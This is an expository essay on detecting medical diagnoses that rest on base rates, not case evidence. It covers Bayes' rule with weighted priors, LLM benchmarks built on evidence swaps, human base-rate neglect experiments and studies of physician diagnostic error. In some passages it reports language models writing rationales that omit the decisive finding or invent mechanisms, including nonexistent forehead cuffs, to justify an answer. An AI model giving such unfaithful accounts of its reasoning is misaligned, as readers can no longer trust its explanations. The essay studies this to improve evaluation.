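# Detecting explanations driven by base rates rather than the specific case evidence

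## What a diagnosis owes to base rates and what it owes to the case

Anyone who diagnoses a patient or a machine failure draws on general knowledge of which causes are common and on the facts of the case. Large language models now do this kind of work and usually give a written rationale with the answer. A model can name the usual cause and write a convincing rationale without having used the facts of the case. Because the usual cause is often the right one, many such answers are correct, and accuracy alone does not reveal them. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to find out what an answer depended on, mostly using medical cases.

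*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,383 paired test cases, includes a 22-year-old man with sudden, knife-like pain on the right side of his chest. He smokes, he is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In one version of the case, the man has had a pneumothorax himself, and the model correctly diagnosed another. The second version changes only that line of his history, replacing the earlier pneumothorax with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that typically forms in the leg. Such clots can break loose and lodge in the lungs, so the intended answer becomes pulmonary embolism. An old clot does not rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would want a scan before settling the matter, but the model had to choose the likelier diagnosis, and it answered pneumothorax again.

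Chen and colleagues had prompted their models to reason in writing before answering, so they could also examine the rationales behind such errors. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, left the decisive finding out of its reasoning entirely. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but either analyzed it too little or invented a mechanism to reconcile it with the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 also classified the errors, and human experts checked a subset, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The invented mechanisms are the most troublesome for a reader because they make the rationale look like a careful weighing of the evidence.

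### Being common and looking typical

The pull towards pneumothorax could have come from its base rate or its typicality, which writers on the subject often confuse. The *base rate* of a condition is how common it is in the relevant population. *Typicality* is how closely a case resembles the standard picture of a condition. A young smoker with a stabbing pain and an affected relative resembles the textbook pneumothorax patient, and the resemblance would be just as close if pneumothorax were ten times rarer.

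A patient's symptoms can closely fit a disease that the base rate still makes unlikely. Pheochromocytoma, for example, is a tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones, and its classic picture is high blood pressure with attacks of headache, palpitations and sweating. *Does this patient have pheochromocytoma?* (Pourian, Mostafazadeh and Soltani, 2016) reviews a French study of 2,585 patients with high blood pressure, of whom 11 had the tumour, a base rate of about 0.4%. The three symptoms together were 14.6 times as probable in patients with the tumour as in those without it. From those figures, a patient with high blood pressure and all three symptoms has only about a 6% chance of having the tumour. This estimate is uncertain, because when Pourian and colleagues pooled the available studies, the factor fell from 14.6 to 6.3, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 183.

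A common disease can also have untypical symptoms. Chest pain is the standard sign of an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of the blood supply to the heart, yet it may be absent in a third of cases, according to Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*. What counts as typical can change as medical knowledge grows. The review protocol *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors* gives the example of loss of taste, which doctors regarded as an atypical symptom of COVID-19 early in the pandemic but not later.

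### Where a prior comes from

*Case evidence* means the findings, documents or images supplied about the case at hand. The *prior* is the probability a diagnostician assigns to an answer before considering that evidence. Without other information, the prior should equal the base rate in the relevant population, but that population depends on the setting. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a general practitioner and a cardiologist who reasonably interpret the same blood test for heart damage differently, because heart attacks are more common among the cardiologist's patients.

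Unless the prompt states how common the candidate diseases are, a language model's prior comes from *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. The frequency of a disease in medical writing need not match its frequency among patients. *MoBayes* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 working alone on 49 diseases, sorted by how common they are, and found that its accuracy dropped sharply on the rare ones. The paper attributes the drop to training text, where some diseases appear far more often than others. That may well be right, but the drop alone does not establish it. The model might just know less about rare diseases. Even a diagnostician who knew the base rates perfectly would miss rare diseases more often than common ones, because a rare disease needs stronger evidence to become the most likely diagnosis.

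### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much stronger is a matter of arithmetic. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how many times more probable that finding is under one diagnosis than under another. Habibzadeh's worked case is a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive in 72% of men with the cancer and 7% of men without it, which makes the likelihood ratio of a positive result about 10. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

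posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two probabilities. If a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and a 20% chance of not having it, the odds of disease are 4 to 1. Posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose disease A is ten times as common as disease B among patients with the same complaint, so the prior odds are 10 to 1 for A. The examination then reveals a finding that is 30 times as probable in patients with B as in patients with A. Multiplying 10 by 1/30 gives 1/3, so the odds are now 3 to 1 for B. If A and B are the only candidates, B has a probability of 75%. A model that still names A has made a mistake, even though A is more common among patients with this complaint.

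If the finding were weaker, only five times as probable under B as under A, the odds would be 10 × 1/5, or 2 to 1 in favour of A. The finding would count against A, but A would still be the better answer. With these base rates, the answer should change only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10, so an evaluator who has no estimate of the ratio cannot tell whether a model that stayed with the common disease was wrong.

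### What may lie behind the common answer

When a model names the common disease, the prior may have determined the answer, which would then have been the same whatever the findings. This resembles what doctors call premature closure, deciding before they have gathered enough information to exclude the alternatives, except that here the information was already in the prompt. But the model may equally have used the prior correctly, as in the example with the weaker finding, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out correct use of the prior by starting from cases in which their source data gave the two competing diagnoses almost equal probability, less than 0.5% apart. The altered finding should then easily change which diagnosis is more likely, although the model's own prior may have been much more lopsided than the one in the data.

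The rationale raises a separate problem, because someone can write an explanation after the answer is fixed. A *faithful explanation* states the factors that produced the answer, and a fluent one may not. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 114 psychology graduate students a short character sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather dull man with a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people, and asked which field he was probably studying. The students' top choices were computer science and engineering. The researchers then told them that Tom W. was training to teach handicapped children, and asked for a theory of why. Only 24% of the students mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most found reasons for his choice in the same sketch, for instance in a remark about his deep moral sense, or in psychodynamic speculation. Since the sketch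 could be used to justify either career, it did not explain why he would choose one over the other.

Language models produce somewhat similar rationales. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o1 model answered a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. The model advised measuring again, the usual response to a doubtful reading, and supported this advice by referring to special forehead cuffs that do not exist. Kim and colleagues treat this as a familiar pattern overriding the facts of the case. The false reason suggests that the model justified its advice after settling on it, but the model may instead have reached the advice through the false belief that such cuffs exist.

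### The opposite error

*Base-rate neglect* is the tendency to give the prior too little weight once specific evidence is available. The same students showed it when more than 95% of them judged Tom W. more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education. They did so even though a comparable group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science, and even though they had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch of him. The standard medical example is breast cancer screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a base rate of 1% and a test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly gives 90% of healthy women a negative result. Only about 7% of the women who test positive then have cancer, a figure that surprises many physicians.

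Psychologists also use the term *conservatism* for revising too little in light of evidence. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) warns that an answer too close to the prior may reflect an overweighted prior or underweighted evidence, and that the behaviour alone does not show which. The same difficulty applies to any model of judgement that gives the two separate weights.

Language models do not consistently favor either base rates or case evidence. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as much as people do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) got near-optimal answers from two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when they asked which of two hospital workers was the doctor after telling the models that one of them had performed surgery. However, in at least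 99% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. Evidence that strong decides the question under almost any prior, so we learn little from the task about how the models would weigh a real prior against a moderate finding.

### Why accuracy is not enough

In the earlier example of diseases A and B, a model might be tested on 110 patients, 100 with A and 10 with B. A model that always answers A, without reading any findings, scores 91%. If the test contains only typical cases of A, that model scores 100%, and so does one that weighs every finding properly. More cases like these won't distinguish the two models, because the prior and the evidence support the same answer in each case.

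Models with similar accuracy can differ in how they respond to changed evidence. MedEinst pairs each case with a twin whose evidence is altered to support a different diagnosis. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy on the original cases, 54.3% and 53.6%. Among the originals each model got right, GPT-5 repeated its diagnosis for the altered twin 51.9% of the time and Gemini 60.9%, an error called *persistence*. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in only 15.8% of pairs.

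In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 217 pairs of clinician-written cases about mothers and children, and the models did better. GPT-5.4 working alone and the older GPT-4o with access to reference documents each still got only 77.4% of the original cases right. On the twins of those cases, GPT-5.4 was wrong 25.6% of the time and GPT-4o 39.9%. These rates include any wrong answer to the twin, so they overstate persistence somewhat. Across the eight set-ups tested, accuracy on the original cases exceeded accuracy on whole pairs by roughly 17 to 31 points according to the paper's results table, but its abstract gives 16 to 28.

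An *evidence swap* tests whether a diagnosis depends on the case by replacing the decisive evidence, keeping the question fixed and checking whether the answer changes as it should. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) uses a milder variant that removes or rewrites one group of findings and has the model score the same candidate diagnoses again. Interpreting the results still requires knowing how the model should respond. For example, lupus often affects the skin, so removing the skin findings from a control case of lupus can appropriately lower its score.

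The evaluator can also keep the evidence fixed and change the prior. Kahneman and Tversky did this with people half a century ago. They told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, told another that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and asked both for the probability that each man was an engineer. Because both groups read the same sketches, the likelihood ratio cancels out when we compare their odds. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should be about 5.4 times the first group's (70/30 ÷ 30/70), however informative the sketch. The average estimates were 50% and 55%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. People gave the correct 30% and 70% when they had no sketch, but the median answer in both groups was 50% when they had a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's profession.

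## How Bayes' rule separates a justified prior from neglected evidence

When Kahneman and Tversky changed the prior, people's estimates hardly moved. When Chen and colleagues changed the findings, language models often kept their diagnosis. One formula can describe both results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each term can then carry a weight:

log posterior odds = w_p × log prior odds + w_e × log likelihood ratio

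The prior weight, w_p, and the evidence weight, w_e, set how strongly the prior and the findings count. Both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. A person with w_p below 1 partly neglects base rates. If a model's w_e is 0, it gives the same answer as it would without the findings. *Two base rates, two weights* credits this way of writing the rule to Grether in 1980. The formula describes only how answers vary with the prior and the findings, so a model can behave as if w_e were 0.5 without calculating any such weight.

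### When keeping the common answer is right

In the earlier example, disease A was ten times as common as disease B, and a finding 30 times as probable under B raised the probability of B to 75%. Suppose a model has a w_e of 0.5. The finding's likelihood ratio is then reduced from 30 to its square root, about 5.5, so the odds are 10 to 5.5 in favour of A. The model gives B a probability of about 35% and wrongly keeps A as the more probable disease.

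If the finding is only four times as probable under B, Bayes' rule leaves B at 29%, and keeping A is right. Persistence is therefore an error only when the new evidence is strong enough to overturn the prior. Other weights give these results:

| Weights | Chance of B when the likelihood ratio is 30 | Chance of B when it is 4 | Ratio needed to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_p = 1, w_e = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 75% | 29% | above 10 |
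| w_p = 1, w_e = 0.5 | 35% | 17% | above 100 |
| w_p = 2, w_e = 1 | 23% | 4% | above 100 |
| w_p = 1, w_e = 0 | 9% | 9% | no ratio is enough |
| w_p = 0, w_e = 1 | 97% | 80% | above 1 |

A model that ignores base rates altogether, as in the bottom row, chooses wrongly only when the finding is weak, so it would score perfectly on a test made up entirely of strong findings.

This analysis assumes that the evaluator has the right likelihood ratio, which is harder to determine when a case contains several findings. For example, two findings might each be six times as probable under B. If they occur independently among patients with each disease, together they are 36 times as probable under B, and B becomes the better answer. If the second finding always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 6 and A remains the better answer. An evaluator who multiplied the two ratios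 anyway would mark a correct model wrong and estimate its w_e as 0.5, because the correct ratio of 6 is the square root of the evaluator's 36.

A weight below 1 can thus be a sensible correction for overlapping evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that includes such a correction. A language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the observations look if the event will happen, and how typical they look if it will not. The system uses these ratings in place of likelihoods. A coefficient below 1 can then shrink the weight of each piece of evidence to improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

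### What the answers can reveal about the weights

An evaluator needs cases in which the prior and the evidence conflict, because cases in which they agree reveal little about the weights. Even then, the chosen diagnosis alone cannot distinguish an overweighted prior from underweighted evidence. Doubling w_p and halving w_e both raise the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 100, so the two models make identical choices. Varying the prior does not help, because the required ratio always equals the prior odds raised to the power w_p/w_e. The evaluator can therefore infer the ratio of the weights from the model's choices, but not their individual sizes. Estimating that ratio requires findings of graded strength, so that the evaluator can see where the model switches. The hospital-worker questions used by Vitali and Banaji could not provide such findings, because the models treated the evidence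 as almost conclusive.

Reported probabilities carry more information, but a single one can't determine both weights. A model that gives B a 35% chance in the first example may have a w_p of 1 and a w_e of 0.5, but a w_p of about 1.74 and a w_e of 1 fit equally well. A second case with the weaker finding would distinguish these pairs, because the first gives B a 17% chance and the second gives it 7%. An evaluator can also choose cases that remove one term from the formula. Only w_e matters if A and B are equally common, because the log prior odds are then zero, and only w_p matters if the finding is equally probable under both diseases.

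Economists and psychologists estimate the weights in a similar way. In the experiment in *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), people saw two sequences of red and blue balls and stated their beliefs after each. A regression then related each person's final belief to their first and to the balls drawn in between. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, both coefficients equal 1.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used a correlation-based measure and found that larger and more capable language models revise their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule. But a model that always moved its beliefs exactly half as far as it should would still correlate perfectly with the rule, so a high score is compatible with a w_e of 0.5. All the models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) still departed from Bayes' rule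 when instructed to follow it.

An evaluator can also misread ratings by ignoring how common a sign is. When a disease becomes more common in a set of cases, its signs usually do too, and a rating of how well a sign predicts the disease may depend on both frequencies. *Two base rates, two weights* shows mathematically that an analysis that includes only the disease's frequency can make a perfectly calibrated judge appear to severely neglect base rates.

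### How people weigh base rates

Kahneman and Tversky's engineer and lawyer problem allows a rough estimate of w_p, the weight on the prior. Bayes' rule requires the two groups' odds to differ by a factor of 5.4. With a prior weight of w_p, that factor becomes 5.4 to the power w_p, regardless of w_e. The observed factor was about 1.2, which corresponds to a w_p of roughly 0.12. When people had no sketch, they answered correctly, which corresponds to a w_p of 1, so the weight evidently depends on the task as well as the person.

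Kahneman and Tversky explained this by *representativeness*. On their account, people rank the possible answers only by how well each one fits the description, here called typicality, and treat the result as a ranking by probability.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) objected that people also ignore base rates when there is no description to compare with a stereotype. Her main example was a city in which 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident at night was Green, and tests show that this witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds are 15 to 85, so the cab has a 41% chance of being Green. The median and most common answer was 80%, and only about 10% of participants gave an answer close to 41%.

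An answer of 80% is consistent with a w_p of 0, but also with using the base rate fully and giving the testimony a weight of 2.25. Variations on the problem rule out the second explanation. Bar-Hillel and other researchers changed the share of Blue cabs to 60% and 50%, and the witness's accuracy to 60% and 50%. The typical answer followed the witness's accuracy every time. With equal numbers of cabs, a weight of 2.25 on the testimony would have produced an answer of 96%.

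Participants seemed to ignore the base rate even in a problem that Bar-Hillel wrote without a witness. Errors in the witness problem may have come from assuming that someone who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of being right on a particular occasion. In the new problem, participants read that suicide was three times as frequent among single young adults as among married ones, and that 80% of young adults were married. They then estimated how many of 100 suicides were single people. The correct answer is 43, but the median answer among 37 participants was 75, which is the result of ignoring how many young adults are married.

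Maya Bar-Hillel argued that people leave out base rates they consider irrelevant. When earlier researchers offered participants an argument that both the base rate and the witness mattered, half still chose the statement that only the witness did. The published version of her study, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), reports that people combine the two when they seem equally relevant, for instance because the base rate is causally connected to the case.

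Two decades later, Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates, but how much depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is more informative than the case evidence. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as neglect, since a person with a w_p of 0.4 uses the base rate but less than Bayes' rule requires. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, accepted that the literature can be interpreted differently depending on which hypothesis researchers set out to reject, and argued that perfect Bayesian use was no longer the appropriate hypothesis for that role.

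Later experiments have estimated the weight directly. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an average w_p of 0.45. About 12% of individual predictions matched Bayes' rule, and about 5% ignored the base rate completely. Neglect was milder than in the classic problems, which the paper attributes to the task being abstract and covering many combinations of probabilities.

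But an average of 0.45 may describe hardly anyone. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, fitted each participant's data separately and found two groups, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and another that almost fully accounted for it. A language model's average could similarly come from the model using the findings fully in some cases and not at all in others.

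The evidence weight w_e also doesn't have to be constant. Participants in *Fooling Yourself* (2026) gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs and too much to new signals, and they gave extra weight to signals that confirmed those beliefs. Estimating w_e from confirming signals would therefore overstate how much the same people respond to the contradicting evidence that an evidence swap supplies.

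The source of a piece of information also affects how much weight people give it. In the experiments in *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference* (2002), either the prior or the diagnostic evidence could come from participants' own beliefs or from statistics they were given. Both kinds of information influenced the answers, but information from their beliefs tended to dominate. People can also keep using a base rate after the facts have made it irrelevant. According to *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, people who learned decisive facts about a particular man and woman set the base rates aside in their explicit judgements, but their implicit beliefs still reflected those base rates.

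Even extensive feedback may not fully correct base-rate neglect. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people 200 rounds of feedback on a simple updating problem. Most people neglected the base rate at first, and after the last round the group was still not as close to Bayes' rule as a control group whose version of the task made that mistake impossible.

### Which base rate is the right one

The cab problem states the base rate. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, as Koehler stressed, and the choice among them can determine which answer is correct. The earlier finding was five times as probable under B as under A. If A is ten times as common as B, as it might be in the general population, A is still more likely after the finding. In a specialist clinic where A is only twice as common, the same finding gives B a 71% chance. In a benchmark with equal numbers of A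 and B cases, B's chance is 83%. A model that answers A based on the general population would therefore be marked wrong on the benchmark, even if it gave the finding the same weight as the benchmark's answer key does.

The relevant base rate for a diagnosis that will guide treatment is the rate among patients who come to that clinic with that complaint. A narrower group gives a more specific prior, but the evaluator must then not count the facts that define the group again as findings. If the prior is the rate among young men who smoke, it already includes the patient's age, sex and smoking. Narrow groups also contain fewer patients, so their rates are less certain. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a reply to Koehler, argues that knowing a base rate may permit someone to adopt it as a probability without requiring them to, and that in some cases there may be no single definite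 probability to adopt.

The frequencies in a model's training data are a poor substitute for any of these rates. For example, von Felten and colleagues note that a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak may later diagnose dengue too often and miss colds and influenza. They built a small version of such a tool from artificial data and had 46 people use it to classify fictitious patients. The skewed training data made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the tool and reinforced their neglect of base rates.

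When the disease frequencies in the benchmark and the clinic are both known, Bayes' rule can correct a model's odds. If a model has correctly learned from a balanced benchmark that the odds are 5 to 1 for B, but A is ten times as common as B in the clinic, dividing the odds by 10 gives 2 to 1 for A. The correction works only if each disease produces the finding equally often in both places. Referral can change that also, because specialists tend to see the more severe or puzzling cases. The frequencies in a language model's training text are usually unknown, so an evaluator cannot simply apply this correction, even in the near-tied cases of MedEinst.

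One solution is to judge diagnosticians against their own beliefs. Rottman (2016), in *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate*, compared physicians' estimates after a test result with what Bayes' rule implied from their own views of the base rate and the test. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* applied the idea to the engineers and lawyers problem by first asking participants how likely each description was in either group. This approach separates poor weighing of evidence from poor knowledge, because a physician who believes a rare disease is common can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

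The evaluator could instead state the base rate in the prompt, but how far new evidence should move that rate depends on how much evidence it is based on. For example, two clinics might each have found A in half of their patients with some complaint, one from 10 records and the other from 100. Each then sees ten more such patients, nine of whom have A. If both clinics considered all rates equally plausible before seeing any records, the first should now expect A in 68% of future patients and the second in 54%. A prompt that states only the 50% rate doesn't show which update is right. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that Bayes' rule determines how to treat a stated rate only when combined with assumptions about its source. A model that partly discounts a rate given without a source is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

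### What a sound test needs

Before scoring any answers, an evaluator has to decide which population the cases represent, and should tell the model what that population is and where the base rates come from. The evaluator should also use the prompt to ask for the most probable diagnosis. Otherwise a model may name B, which has a probability of 29%, because B is dangerous and a doctor should exclude it first. That may be good medicine, but it looks like neglect of the base rate.

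The likelihood ratio for the altered finding needs to account for everything left unchanged in the case. Such ratios are rarely exact, so the intended answer should be correct across the plausible range. With prior odds of 10 to 1, a range of 30 to 100 is acceptable, but a range of 5 to 20 is not, because the more likely answer changes at 10. The pooled estimate for the three symptoms of pheochromocytoma could not support an answer key, because at the lower end of its interval the symptoms count against the tumour.

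The test also needs cases where the findings are too weak to overturn the prior, so that changing the answer is a mistake. To estimate w_p and w_e separately, the evaluator should present several strengths of evidence under at least two priors and record the model's probabilities as well as its diagnoses. The evaluator should also report results for each case, because an average can hide that a model uses the findings only some of the time.

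Swaps should run in both directions, from the common disease (A) to the rare one (B) and back. A model that relies too heavily on the prior will tend to keep a diagnosis of A after the swap but readily change a diagnosis of B. If it keeps its original diagnosis in both directions, the prior is probably not the cause, and the model may have missed the altered line and relied on the rest of the case.

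## Studies of physicians who settle on a diagnosis too early

Physicians, too, sometimes keep a first diagnosis when other findings count against it. Clinical researchers have studied these errors by reviewing patient records and by giving doctors written cases in controlled experiments. They have named several kinds of error, but writers often use the names loosely.

*Premature closure* has two common definitions. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes it as stopping the diagnostic process before gathering or verifying all the information. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, use it to mean failing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis, which can happen even when the doctor has every test result.

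*Error and discrepancy in radiology* defines *anchoring* as fixing on an early impression and discounting later information that conflicts with it. *Availability bias* means overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily, perhaps after the doctor saw a similar patient the day before. In terms of Bayes' rule, availability distorts the prior and anchoring gives later findings too little weight. A doctor who stops investigating early may never obtain those findings.

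### How stored pictures of disease speed up diagnosis

Experienced doctors tend to form their first hypotheses by recognizing a pattern. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a fast comparison of the case with earlier patients and with mental pictures of typical cases, often called *illness scripts*. A few striking findings bring a script to mind, and the doctor uses it to anticipate what else to expect. If the rest of the patient's story seems to fit, the doctor reaches a diagnosis within moments, and it is usually correct.

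The method fails when the striking finding is unrelated to the present illness. Mamede and colleagues give the example of a patient with an overactive thyroid who complains of muscle weakness and takes pravastatin, one of a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs that can damage muscle. The doctor may immediately think of the drug and never connect the less conspicuous signs of thyroid disease. The resemblance to a drug side effect is real but rests on one finding. Because the comparison is largely unconscious, doctors seldom notice and correct the mistake.

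### What reviews of past errors found

Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine, found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, and 33 of those died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into failures of thinking, failures of the system, and "no fault" causes, such as a disease with misleading symptoms.

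*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 7% of the errors were no-fault, 19% were system-related and 28% were cognitive. Most of the rest evidently had both system-related and cognitive causes, since *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that three quarters had some cognitive cause. Graber and colleagues divided the cognitive causes into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Premature closure, which they classed as faulty synthesis, was the most common single cause. Lack of knowledge accounted for only about 3%.

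Other reviewers have blamed lack of knowledge far more often. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a review of closed malpractice claims, reviewers attributed 79% of 181 errors to failures of judgement and 48% to lack of knowledge; an error could have several causes. The most common breakdown was failure to order an appropriate test, which occurred in 55% of errors. Schiff, Hasan and Kim (2009), in *Diagnostic error in medicine*, likewise found that the 583 errors doctors reported to them arose most often in ordering, reporting and following up tests. A testing failure may mean that a doctor stopped investigating too early, but it can also mean that a laboratory result was lost.

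Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, examined 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments. Each doctor involved agreed to go through the case in detail and reconstruct their thinking. The reviewers counted 168 instances of bias, between five and six per case. They found anchoring in 16 cases and premature closure in ten. In seven they found *posterior probability error*, the assumption that a patient has the same condition as on earlier visits. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases.

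One of those five gaps involved a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, who apparently ruled out a blood clot in the lungs because the chest X-ray was normal, not knowing that a normal X-ray does not exclude one. A reviewer who saw only the record could easily have mistaken this gap for premature closure.

All these reviews also start from errors, so they do not measure how often doctors stop considering alternatives early when their diagnosis is correct. If doctors do this in half of their wrong diagnoses and half of their correct ones, early stopping does not help predict error. An evaluator needs both rates, just as calculating a likelihood ratio requires the frequency of a finding under both diagnoses.

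In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2013) had pathologists diagnose cases on a computer and used preset definitions to identify patterns of behaviour that counted as biases. One or more of these patterns appeared in 51.2% of the wrong diagnoses and 21.0% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.4. The patterns are therefore informative but far from conclusive, and they may partly reflect the difficulty of a case instead of causing the error. The pathologists were wrong in about two thirds of the cases, so the cases were unusually hard.

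### Judging a diagnosis after learning the outcome

Reviewers of real diagnostic errors know how the case ended. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that this knowledge makes them overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. This effect is called *hindsight bias*, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that counted more than 800 articles on it. Medical records do little to prevent it because, as *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) points out, doctors rarely document the steps of their reasoning and may not be aware of them.

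Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much a case's outcome affects which biases physicians see in it. They recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members they expected to know the subject well. Each physician read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a patient and marked on a list which biases had occurred. The ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

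The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. According to Sherbino and Frank, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, the share of reviews that found a diagnostic error rose from 8% to 60%. Sherbino co-wrote the study.

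An outcome can be evidence about a decision when part of the decision is hidden. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, we may reasonably suspect poor technique that nobody saw. But here the physicians could read the workup, which was the same whichever ending followed, so the ending gave them no further information about the steps the doctor had taken.

The physicians also disagreed about which biases had occurred. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa for the individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so whether one physician found anchoring in a case gave almost no indication of whether another would.

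That result doesn't show that experts can never recognize a bias, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous and left more room for disagreement than a flagrant example would. The sample was small, and the literature defines several biases vaguely, as the researchers acknowledged. Still, hospitals most need reliable reviews for ambiguous cases.

Croskerry and Campbell, writing after this study, called all the biases in their own review only "probable" because nobody can observe a bias directly. They distinguished hindsight, which is learning from experience, from hindsight bias, which distorts the past, and argued that knowledgeable and objective reviewers can keep the distortion small. But Zwaan's physicians were also knowledgeable, and a case's ending still roughly doubled the number of biases they counted. Interviewing the doctors involved adds information missing from the record, but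 by then those doctors also know they were wrong.

Rationales written by language models present the same hazard. Chen and colleagues classified the reasoning behind wrong answers only, so their results don't show how often correct answers come with equally poor rationales. A grader can partly avoid this problem by reading a mix of rationales for right and wrong answers without knowing which are which.

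### Experiments on recent cases and distracting findings

Experimenters can change one circumstance, keep the rest of the case the same and count the diagnoses, so they don't need a reviewer to judge the reasoning. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) used this method with 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause.

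The second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of a possible 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They gave the diagnosis from the first round about twice as often when they had recently seen it (1.44 times per resident, against 0.72). The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others. Each group had 18 people, too few to conclude that a year of experience creates the bias, but the bias evidently does not affect everyone equally.

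A misleading example can also come from outside the clinic. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed an unrelated study, the residents diagnosed cases that superficially resembled one disease or the other. Their accuracy was 0.56 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other. Reading about a disease does not make it more common among patients, so the residents had no reason to change their prior.

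Distracting findings within a case can have a larger effect. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, prepared 12 cases in three forms: without a distracting finding, with one near the beginning and with one near the end. The finding strongly suggested a particular disease but was unrelated to the patient's problem. The 72 residents correctly diagnosed 43% of the complex cases without the distracting finding, 36% when it came late and 18% when it came early.

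Whether a finding appears early or late in the text should not matter to someone who follows Bayes' rule, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. The halved accuracy therefore reflects a fault in how the residents used the case, and a reviewer can see this without estimating how strong the finding was or whether the first impression was reasonable. The comparison does not show whether the residents read the later findings carelessly or read them and explained them away.

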